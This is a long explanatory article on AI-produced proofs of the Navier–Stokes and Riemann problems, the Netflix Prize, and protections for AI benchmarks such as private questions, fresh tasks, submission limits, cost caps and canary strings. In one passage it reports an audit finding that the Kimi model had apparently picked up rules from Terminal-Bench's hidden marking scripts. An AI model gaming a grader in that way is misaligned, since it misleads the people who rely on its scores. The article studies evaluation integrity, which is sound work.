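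On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars, more than the $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

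The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would be enough. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, smooth flows last forever in two of the statements and can break down in the other two. The two about breakdown, labelled C and D, allow an outside force, and OpenAI claims to have proved both.

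If OpenAI's proof is correct, it meets the Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording of the Navier-Stokes problem, which allows an applied force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* asked whether a blowup under such a force qualifies, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. Fefferman told Quanta he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", and the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled".

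It still leaves open whether a fluid left to itself can blow up, which many people would have thought was the prize question. Statement A says that smooth flows in unbounded space last forever when there is no outside force. A blowup that needs a force does not contradict this, so A and C could both be true. A blowup without a force would refute A and also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth. The prize's wording thus gave solvers an easier route than answering the question about an undisturbed fluid.

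This route is still not trivial, because the force must be smooth. With a sufficiently irregular force, a mathematician could more or less put the blowup in by hand. By 2023, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They built the solution from infinitely many layers. Each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower motion already present amplifies until the correction dominates (Tao 2026). Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was too irregular for the prize. OpenAI says that in its solution, the large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

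Fefferman gave Quanta a similar reason for posing the problem in a space without walls. A singularity in a container may arise from the fluid's contact with the boundary, but without a boundary "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning would favour a blowup without an outside force. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper in which they claim to have found such a blowup. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. If it is correct, the problem is solved on either reading, and the choice of reading matters mainly for credit.

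### Who would deserve the money

OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, but this may have little formal effect because the rules have no procedure for claiming it. The institute follows the mathematical literature and decides for itself which published solutions to consider.

OpenAI instead presents the proof as evidence of how fast its models are improving, which makes it a test result again, subject to the usual questions. OpenAI tried its model on all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. One success chosen from several attempts is weak evidence of how often the model would solve problems this hard. The lack of further solutions is also little evidence of what the model can't do, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems when Navier–Stokes looked promising. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far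 beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

Earlier work could affect who receives an award. Under the rules, the institute must pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on insights that others had already published, and it may include those people in the prize. Quanta reports that the AI-assisted teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. On the social network Mathstodon, a user called theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to the two of them because the institute could not give it to an AI. But the rule is about including earlier authors in an award, so it is unclear whether they could receive the whole sum.

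The rule is less helpful in the dispute between OpenAI and Buckmaster. He and Alpöge released AI-assisted proofs of blowup for several fluid equations, including Euler's with a smooth force, twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing rumours of their progress. Buckmaster questioned whether it had also drawn on drafts that the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. In its announcement, it said it could not rule out that data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but according to Hindustan Times, it has also said that an internal investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders cannot check either statement. The prize rules mention only published insights, so they don't clearly cover private drafts. If the institute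 cannot settle who deserves credit, it may make no award.

The race also damaged the work. Tao writes that Alpöge and Buckmaster had to release their results "far earlier than planned", and Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers could "only be described as AI slop". In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, clear writing was the unrewarded task. The institute's rules include no bonus for announcing first, but announcing first brings prestige, and OpenAI had already decided that it did not need the money.

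### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as the new Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that the real part of all these other zeros is exactly 1/2. If so, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below any given number is as small as possible.

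Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could read that much code, so confidence in the proof depends on whether the code proves the right statement and whether the checking software works. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, reports that the statement is right and the software works.

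Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The reviewers used two separate programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, which makes it much less likely that he had proved an easier one by mistake. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result, including some by outside developers in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The reviewers ran these checks on an inert copy of the proof so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

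Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Without this check, someone could have added the conclusion as an assumption unnoticed. An error now seems very unlikely.

Understanding the proof is a different matter. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, and that Alpöge warned his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*,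 the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement in helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

These objections show that the proof was itself partly a stand-in for what mathematicians hoped to learn from it. In March, Tao had explained that mathematicians value problems like this one partly because a solution should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Until recently, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so a proof that convinced them usually also taught them something. Software can now verify a proof before anyone understands why it works. This resembles extremal Goodhart, because the link between a proof being correct and people learning from it held for proofs they could read, but may fail for a proof that is 17 million lines long.

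The failure may be temporary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains some of the mathematics, and other researchers are studying the code. A more readable proof may also come from Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who has released an incomplete 900-page draft that uses a different approach and no AI. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps. The rules allow the institute to divide a prize among several solvers, but give no guidance on how to weigh an earlier machine-checked proof against a later readable one.

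### What the December update settled

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) changes none of the rules. It acknowledges that the institute wrote them when computers and formal proof checking were much less developed, but says the principles behind them "remain valid" and the slow evaluation is still worthwhile. It does not state whether a proof produced by AI can win or who would receive the money. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that same week, "We haven't decided," in remarks quoted by The Week.

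The update indicates how the institute may interpret its own rules. In it, the institute expects a long journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The 2018 rules require general acceptance and never mention understanding, but the update says that acceptance "flows from understanding". On this reading, the Lean check alone would not be enough. Requiring understanding would bring the prize closer to what the institute wanted from a proof, but it would also make the outcome harder to predict, since mathematicians can agree that a proof is correct far more easily than they can agree on how well they understand it.

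The rules describe possible winners as persons and do not mention AI. Alpöge's case looks simpler than OpenAI's because he is a named person who says he worked with AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges work by both mathematicians and models. To award the Navier–Stokes prize, the institute might have to decide which people count as the solvers.

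The two-year wait begins when a qualifying outlet publishes a solution, not when the solution is announced. If a journal published one of these proofs in January 2027, the proof's authors could not win before January 2029. The institute can relax its requirements for the outlet if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but the rules have no such exception for the wait.

The checking had reached different stages when the update appeared:

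| Claim | Version for human readers | Computer check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Paper released | OpenAI checked it in Lean and published the code | Less confidence among researchers than in the Riemann proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 79-page paper | Incomplete, as of late November | A file of numerical data that a key step needs |
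| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge) | Four-page note and another mathematician's explanatory draft | Many independent checks | No full explanation that people can follow |

The lower confidence in OpenAI's proof comes from a BBC report summarised by UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* adds that reviewers recently found flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean work. It does not identify the proofs, so this one may be among them. The flaws were statements that did not match the intended problem, or non-standard assumptions. A Lean check cannot detect such a mismatch because it confirms only what the code states. The Riemann proof has the firmest evidence of correctness of the three, although people understand it least.

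### Why Netflix did not use the winning system

The Netflix Prize falls between a benchmark and a prize for a proof. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix wanted better predictions for its recommendations, so a good score was much more directly useful than a good score on grid puzzles.

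The contest measured error by the root mean square,

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

with ratings from one to five stars. On the hidden test data, Cinematch had an error of 0.9525, so a winner had to reach 0.8572. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival team matched that score to four decimal places but had submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

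Netflix never put the complete winning system into service, although its predictions really were better. Overfitting was not the reason, because Netflix chose the winner using a private part of the test data, as in a Kaggle contest. In a 2012 post on the company's technology blog, the Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico wrote that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The winning entry blended hundreds of models, and the contest did not reward simplicity or low running costs.

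Netflix's goal had also changed. Customers who ordered DVDs chose films to watch days later, but streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately. Netflix could now observe what they played and whether they finished it. A predicted star rating became only one of several things that helped it recommend films well.

Netflix did use two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. They were among the strongest of the 107 models that a team from AT&T combined in 2007 to win a $50,000 progress prize, with an improvement of 8.43%. Matrix factorisation describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network, learns patterns in how people rate groups of films. A blend of the two had an error of about 0.88, roughly three quarters of the way from Cinematch's error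 to the 10% target. Netflix's engineers still had to adapt the methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings, compared with 100 million in the contest, and new ratings that arrived every day.

The prize therefore produced something valuable, but most of that value came before anyone reached the threshold. The last part of the improvement took two more years and earned the $1 million. A limit on computing cost, like ARC's, might have led contestants to build simpler systems that Netflix could use, but the move to streaming would still have made predicting ratings less important.

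## What protects a test and what each protection costs

Netflix chose its winner on test data that contestants never saw, so nobody could win by fitting the public leaderboard. Organisers of AI tests use this protection and several others. Each prevents some of the ways a score can become a worse measure of ability, but it also makes the test more expensive, harder for outsiders to check, or harder to compare with earlier tests.

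| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions or answers | Memorising the test | Leaks during testing, and practice on similar tasks | Outsiders must trust whoever holds the questions |
| Tasks written after entries close | Any exposure to the questions, and tuning by repeated submission | Practice on similar tasks | A long wait, and a different test each time |
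| Regular replacement | The slow build-up of leaks and overfitting | Tuning between replacements | New tasks, and a break in the record |
| Submission limits | Adaptive overfitting | Extra accounts | Less feedback for honest entrants |
| Cost caps | Brute force and large budgets during the test | Money spent on training beforehand | The strongest systems may be shut out |
| Marker strings | Accidental training on the test files | Copies without the marker, and developers who ignore it | Very little |

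### Private questions and answers

Keeping questions secret prevents developers from training models on them, but testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network. Even if a company promises to keep no data, the organiser has to trust it not to change that policy, and trust everyone who handles the questions not to make a mistake. By the paper's rule, the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private puzzles leaked the first time it tested a commercial model on them.

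ARC Prize accepts some risk of leaks and watches for them by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, because a leak would raise the semi-private scores towards the public ones. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a leak would widen the gap instead. The gap also shrinks without a leak when a model gets close to 100% on both sets.

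Keeping a test private also makes its faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because its tasks and marking scripts were public, but outsiders cannot do the same for a private test. Some organisers compromise by publishing part of the test. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers stick to a document it was given, publishes half of its questions. Outsiders can inspect that half, and a model that scores much higher on the public half than on the private half may have trained on the public questions.

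### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping a test private does not help if the organiser has already shared it with a company whose models take it. In November 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that it did not publish. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and in January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

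Epoch said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later explained publicly who owned the problems and who could see them, and announced a separate set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

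There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the test. But such a promise does not rule out using the test to choose between versions of a model, which can also inflate a score. Holding back the solutions makes this harder, though a company could hire mathematicians to solve the problems. A much higher score on the problems whose solutions the developer has than on the 50 others would be a warning sign. But with only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the comparison could reveal only a large effect.

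ARC Prize also takes donations from AI companies, but its policy gives sponsors no access to the private or semi-private tasks and no say over when it publishes results. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. An outside academic panel reviews the policy, but not each result. These rules address the conflict of interest that FrontierMath exposed, but readers still have to trust the foundation to follow them.

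### Whether secrecy keeps a test useful for longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, question how much private test sets help. They studied 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. Their index is

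R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the estimated uncertainty in the difference between them. S approaches 1 as the leading scores bunch together. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation.

One study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that organisers should not rely on secrecy alone as a long-term defence. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than open-ended ones. Age and size mattered more. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the age trend alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

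The lack of a difference between private and public benchmarks is little evidence that privacy doesn't help, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even finding no saturation among the private ones would have been only modest evidence that privacy helps.

The number of saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on how the study estimates uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 85%. With the adjustment, S is 0.79 and the test counts as highly saturated. With all 400 questions, S is about 0.01 and the two models are easy to tell apart. When they repeated their analysis with the full number of questions,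 only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, though their order changed little. Part of the link between size and saturation also comes from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.

Even a larger study of this kind would not show whether keeping questions private prevents inflated scores. Five models that have all mastered a subject will saturate a private test without any cheating. A contaminated test can remain unsaturated if some models have seen more of it than others, as with the four Chinese base models whose average scores depended so much on leaked questions. Private questions may therefore prevent memorisation even if they do little to delay saturation.

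### Tasks written after entries close

One way to protect a test is to use tasks that do not exist until after entries close, so that nobody can memorise them or tune to them by submitting repeatedly. The clearest example in AI is the Konwinski Prize, or K Prize, which Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, announced in December 2024. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), he writes that he loved SWE-bench but wondered how its rankings would change if its test set were not public. His contest uses the same kind of task but collects the test problems only after the deadline. According to Sculley and colleagues, the organisers freeze the entries for three months while new problems accumulate.

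Konwinski offered $1 million to the first entry to solve 90% of the problems. Only open models with open code could compete. Konwinski says in Albergotti's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (2024) that he wanted to encourage small, independent developers. Kaggle supplied the computing power, and the best entry would receive at least $50,000 whatever its score.

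The K Prize's first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. Konwinski was already planning another phase when the first round closed, but no result from a later round appears to be public.

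When Konwinski announced the prize, the best published score on SWE-bench was 55%. It is tempting to put the difference down to cheating or memorisation, but the two scores differ in several other ways:

- The K Prize excluded closed models. Digital Watch presents the 7.5% as the score of "top AI models", but the strongest models of the time could not enter.
- Entries had to run on the computing power that Kaggle supplied, while a company testing its own model on SWE-bench could spend what it liked.
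- Entrants had to submit a finished system and could not adjust it to the test problems.
- The problems may have been harder or less clear. In the widely used Verified edition of SWE-bench, 93 software developers had screened the tasks, with three people reviewing each one, as Epoch AI describes. Konwinski adapted SWE-bench's method of collecting problems, but his announcement mentions no such screening.

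Some evidence also suggests that memorisation explains only part of the difference. *BenchChecker* (2026) identifies SWE-bench Verified tasks that models had probably seen and recalculates the ten leading scores without them. The scores fell by at most 11.8% of their value, which would take a score of 55% to about 49%, still far above 7.5%. On harder tasks, which would take a person one to four hours, every leading score fell by more than 20%. Scores on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, fell by up to 55.9%. The method may miss some exposure, but on these figures the rules and the tasks probably account for much of the gap.

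A fair comparison would run the K Prize entries on SWE-bench under the same limits. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) comes closer. It collects recent GitHub problems, and the best system solved 19.25% of them, while a comparison run on SWE-bench solved 43.2%. The best system also did slightly better on new problems from the software projects in SWE-bench (22.96%) than on problems from other projects (18.89%), though the other projects were generally simpler. This suggests some tuning to the familiar projects, but the difference is only four points, and the overall drop from SWE-bench may partly reflect harder problems.

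AI systems can score highly even on new tasks. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, sets new problems every year. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built for the contest that took the 2026 test live, under the same time, internet and submission limits as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. Because the problems were new, the system could not have memorised the answers, but its models had trained on 22,000 selected programming problems, and the team had used the 2025 contest to guide the final design. The score is excellent evidence of skill at IOI problems and weaker evidence of skill at other kinds of programming.

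The same idea works when the questions already exist but nobody knows the answers. In the CAFA 5 contest, which Sculley and colleagues describe, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that biologists had not yet studied in the laboratory. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. No company could have leaked the answers, but the method only suits fields where researchers regularly find new ones.

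Grading can be the most expensive part of a test. First Proof, which tests AI on new mathematics problems, began with no funding and no formal grading. Its organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. It was also hard to tell how much help people had given the AI. For the second round, the organisers set up a nonprofit, ran the tests themselves and had human referees check every answer.

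### Replacing the tasks regularly

A test that stays in use can lose value even if it starts out well protected. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and called it "increasingly contaminated" 18 months later. ARC Prize plans a new version of its test roughly once a year, partly because tasks become more exposed over time. Other benchmarks draw on sources that keep producing new material. LiveBench, for example, bases questions on recent news articles and scientific papers, and keeps the newest questions private.

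Frequently replacing a test's tasks limits how long developers can tune to one set, but Truong and colleagues' model suggests that developers also learn something about the evaluator's habits from each new set. Replacement also makes scores harder to compare across versions, because a lower score on the new version may mean either that developers had tuned to the old one or that the new tasks are harder.

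The latest version of a widely used index shows how hard these explanations are to separate. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine evaluations. 60% of the index now relies on private test sets or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 3 points in the previous version and is now 12, or 26 counting only open-weight models that people could already download.

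This would happen if the makers of open models had tuned more heavily to public tests. But privacy was only one of several changes. Artificial Analysis dropped three evaluations, added two and revised three others. Some of these changes would widen the gap even if nobody had tuned.

Artificial Analysis revised CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. It began with 70 questions and removed 30 that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both had also solved all 30 removed questions, they would have scored about 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points. Removing questions that both models can answer makes the difference between them look larger.

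All-or-nothing marking has a similar effect. In Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the new evaluations, a model passes a task only if it passes every check. Suppose each task has ten independent checks. If one model passes each check 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, they will complete about 60% and 35% of tasks, so a 5-point gap on each check becomes a gap of about 25 points in tasks completed.

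The individual results do not clearly point to tuning either. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult exam questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where the best closed model leads Kimi by 31 and 29 points, and neither of which Artificial Analysis describes as private. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private programming test, the best open-weight model is 18 points behind. If memorising public questions were the main cause, the gaps should have been largest on the private tests. However, Kimi leads every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and an earlier audit found signs that it had picked up rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden marking scripts. Its lead there and its weak result on the new science version could be due to tuning, but Kimi could also just be good at ordinary computing tasks and poor at science.

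To isolate the effect of tuning, Artificial Analysis would have to test the same models on public and private questions of equal difficulty. It has begun to make this possible for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by publishing some questions on which models now score about as well as on the private ones. If a later model scores much higher on the published questions, tuning will be a likely reason. The company also ran the same models on the old and new versions of the test and found that scores fell by only 2 points on average. Such comparisons cost money, but they show how much of a change in scores comes from the test rather than the models.

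### Limits on submissions and spending

A submission limit slows adaptive overfitting by limiting feedback. E2LMC's *Competition Rules*, for a contest linked to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, allow each team ten entries a day from a single account. At that rate, a team would need 40 days to make the 400 submissions in the coin-toss attack described earlier. A stricter limit gives more protection but leaves honest entrants fewer chances to find mistakes in their systems. The Ladder allows more submissions but reveals less about each one. Neither method protects against a developer that makes its own copy of the test and practises on it.

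A cost cap stops entrants from buying a higher score by running a system for longer, but it also changes what the test measures. On Artificial Analysis's new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting, for $10.04 per task, but only 35 at its lowest, for $0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at full effort, for $1.27. Opus 5.5 wins without a cap, but Sol would probably win under a cap of $1.30 per task, because it could still run at full effort and Opus 5.5 could not.

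Neither ranking is wrong, since some customers want the best answer at any price and others have a budget. Like ARC's limit, a cap does not cover what a developer spends on training beforehand. If an organiser keeps the same cap for several years as computing gets cheaper, part of any improvement in scores will come from lower prices, but changing the cap makes scores harder to compare.

### Marker strings

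A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that the makers of a test put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Outsiders can also use it to detect exposure, because a model is very unlikely to produce the string by chance, and one that can write it out has almost certainly trained on something that contained it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, includes one.

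Markers take almost no effort to add and work well against accidental training on a test, as long as developers look for them. They do not stop anyone from training on the test deliberately, and they make its files easier to find. They fail when someone copies a question into a forum post, a translation or another dataset without the marker. A model that reproduces a marker may have been trained only on a web page discussing it, so the marker alone does not prove that the model was trained on the questions.

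### Contests as the standard of evidence

Sculley and colleagues argue that AI contests already combine the best of these protections, and that researchers should treat contests as the "gold standard" for evaluating generative AI. Machine-learning researchers have traditionally tested a system on new examples of the same kind as its training examples, but Sculley and colleagues think people expect generative AI to handle tasks unlike anything in its training data. On this view, even a question that closely resembles the training data is a poor test, and leaks become the most serious problem in evaluation. A fixed test that anyone can download will eventually leak, so researchers have to choose between a test that others can repeat exactly and one they can trust. Sculley and colleagues would give up exact repetition.

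Contests let hundreds or thousands of teams take a new test at the same time. Their systems run on the organisers' computers without internet access, as in ARC's contest. The results are comparable, and the organisers can then retire the test. Sculley and colleagues want a steady supply of such contests and studies that combine their findings, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

All of the paper's authors worked at Kaggle, which hosts contests of this kind, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument has some independent support. *KompeteAI* (2025) took AI agents that build machine-learning systems, tested them on MLE-Bench, a fixed benchmark made from past Kaggle contests, and then submitted their work to Kaggle itself. The comparable agents all won medals more often on the benchmark than on the real leaderboards. Each agent ran only once in this comparison,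 and the difference may come from how the benchmark divides the data as well as from tuning, but the benchmark still appears to have been a poor substitute for the real contests.

Contests can leak as well, and Sculley and colleagues provide many of the best examples. In a Kaggle contest on finding artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so the timestamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals also had a slightly different numerical precision from the real background, which was enough to identify them. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, some teams found a research paper that described the test data and used it to their advantage. Sculley and colleagues argue that thousands of entrants will quickly find and share such flaws. This seems plausible for many contests, but an entrant who finds a flaw shortly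 before the deadline has a financial reason to keep quiet.

A secure contest can also reward tuning to the format. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a 2026 contest in which more than 4,000 teams trained small add-ons to the same language model to improve its reasoning. The systems had no internet access during the test, and a private leaderboard decided the final ranking, but competitors still worked out how families of puzzles were built and wrote special programs to solve the hardest types. The winning team generated its own practice problems, solved them step by step with programs, and trained the model on the solutions. NVIDIA presents this as good engineering, and some of the methods may be useful elsewhere. But the puzzles tested whether a model could infer a hidden rule, and competitors had often worked out the type of rule themselves. Testing the model on new puzzles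 of the same types would not reveal that it had this help.

The greatest limitation of these contests, as with the ARC Prize, is that they leave out most closed models, which are often the strongest. Live contests can include closed models, but they depend more on trust. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest that OpenAI sponsored. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human finalist scored 4,300. The match is good evidence of ability, because the problems were new and human experts attempted them at the same time. But it does not show how much computing power an ordinary customer would need to get the same result.

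Sculley and colleagues suggest that the companies behind closed models adopt a common standard against collecting test data or training on it. That would make it easier to include those models in contests, but the organisers would depend on promises they could not check, as Epoch did with FrontierMath.
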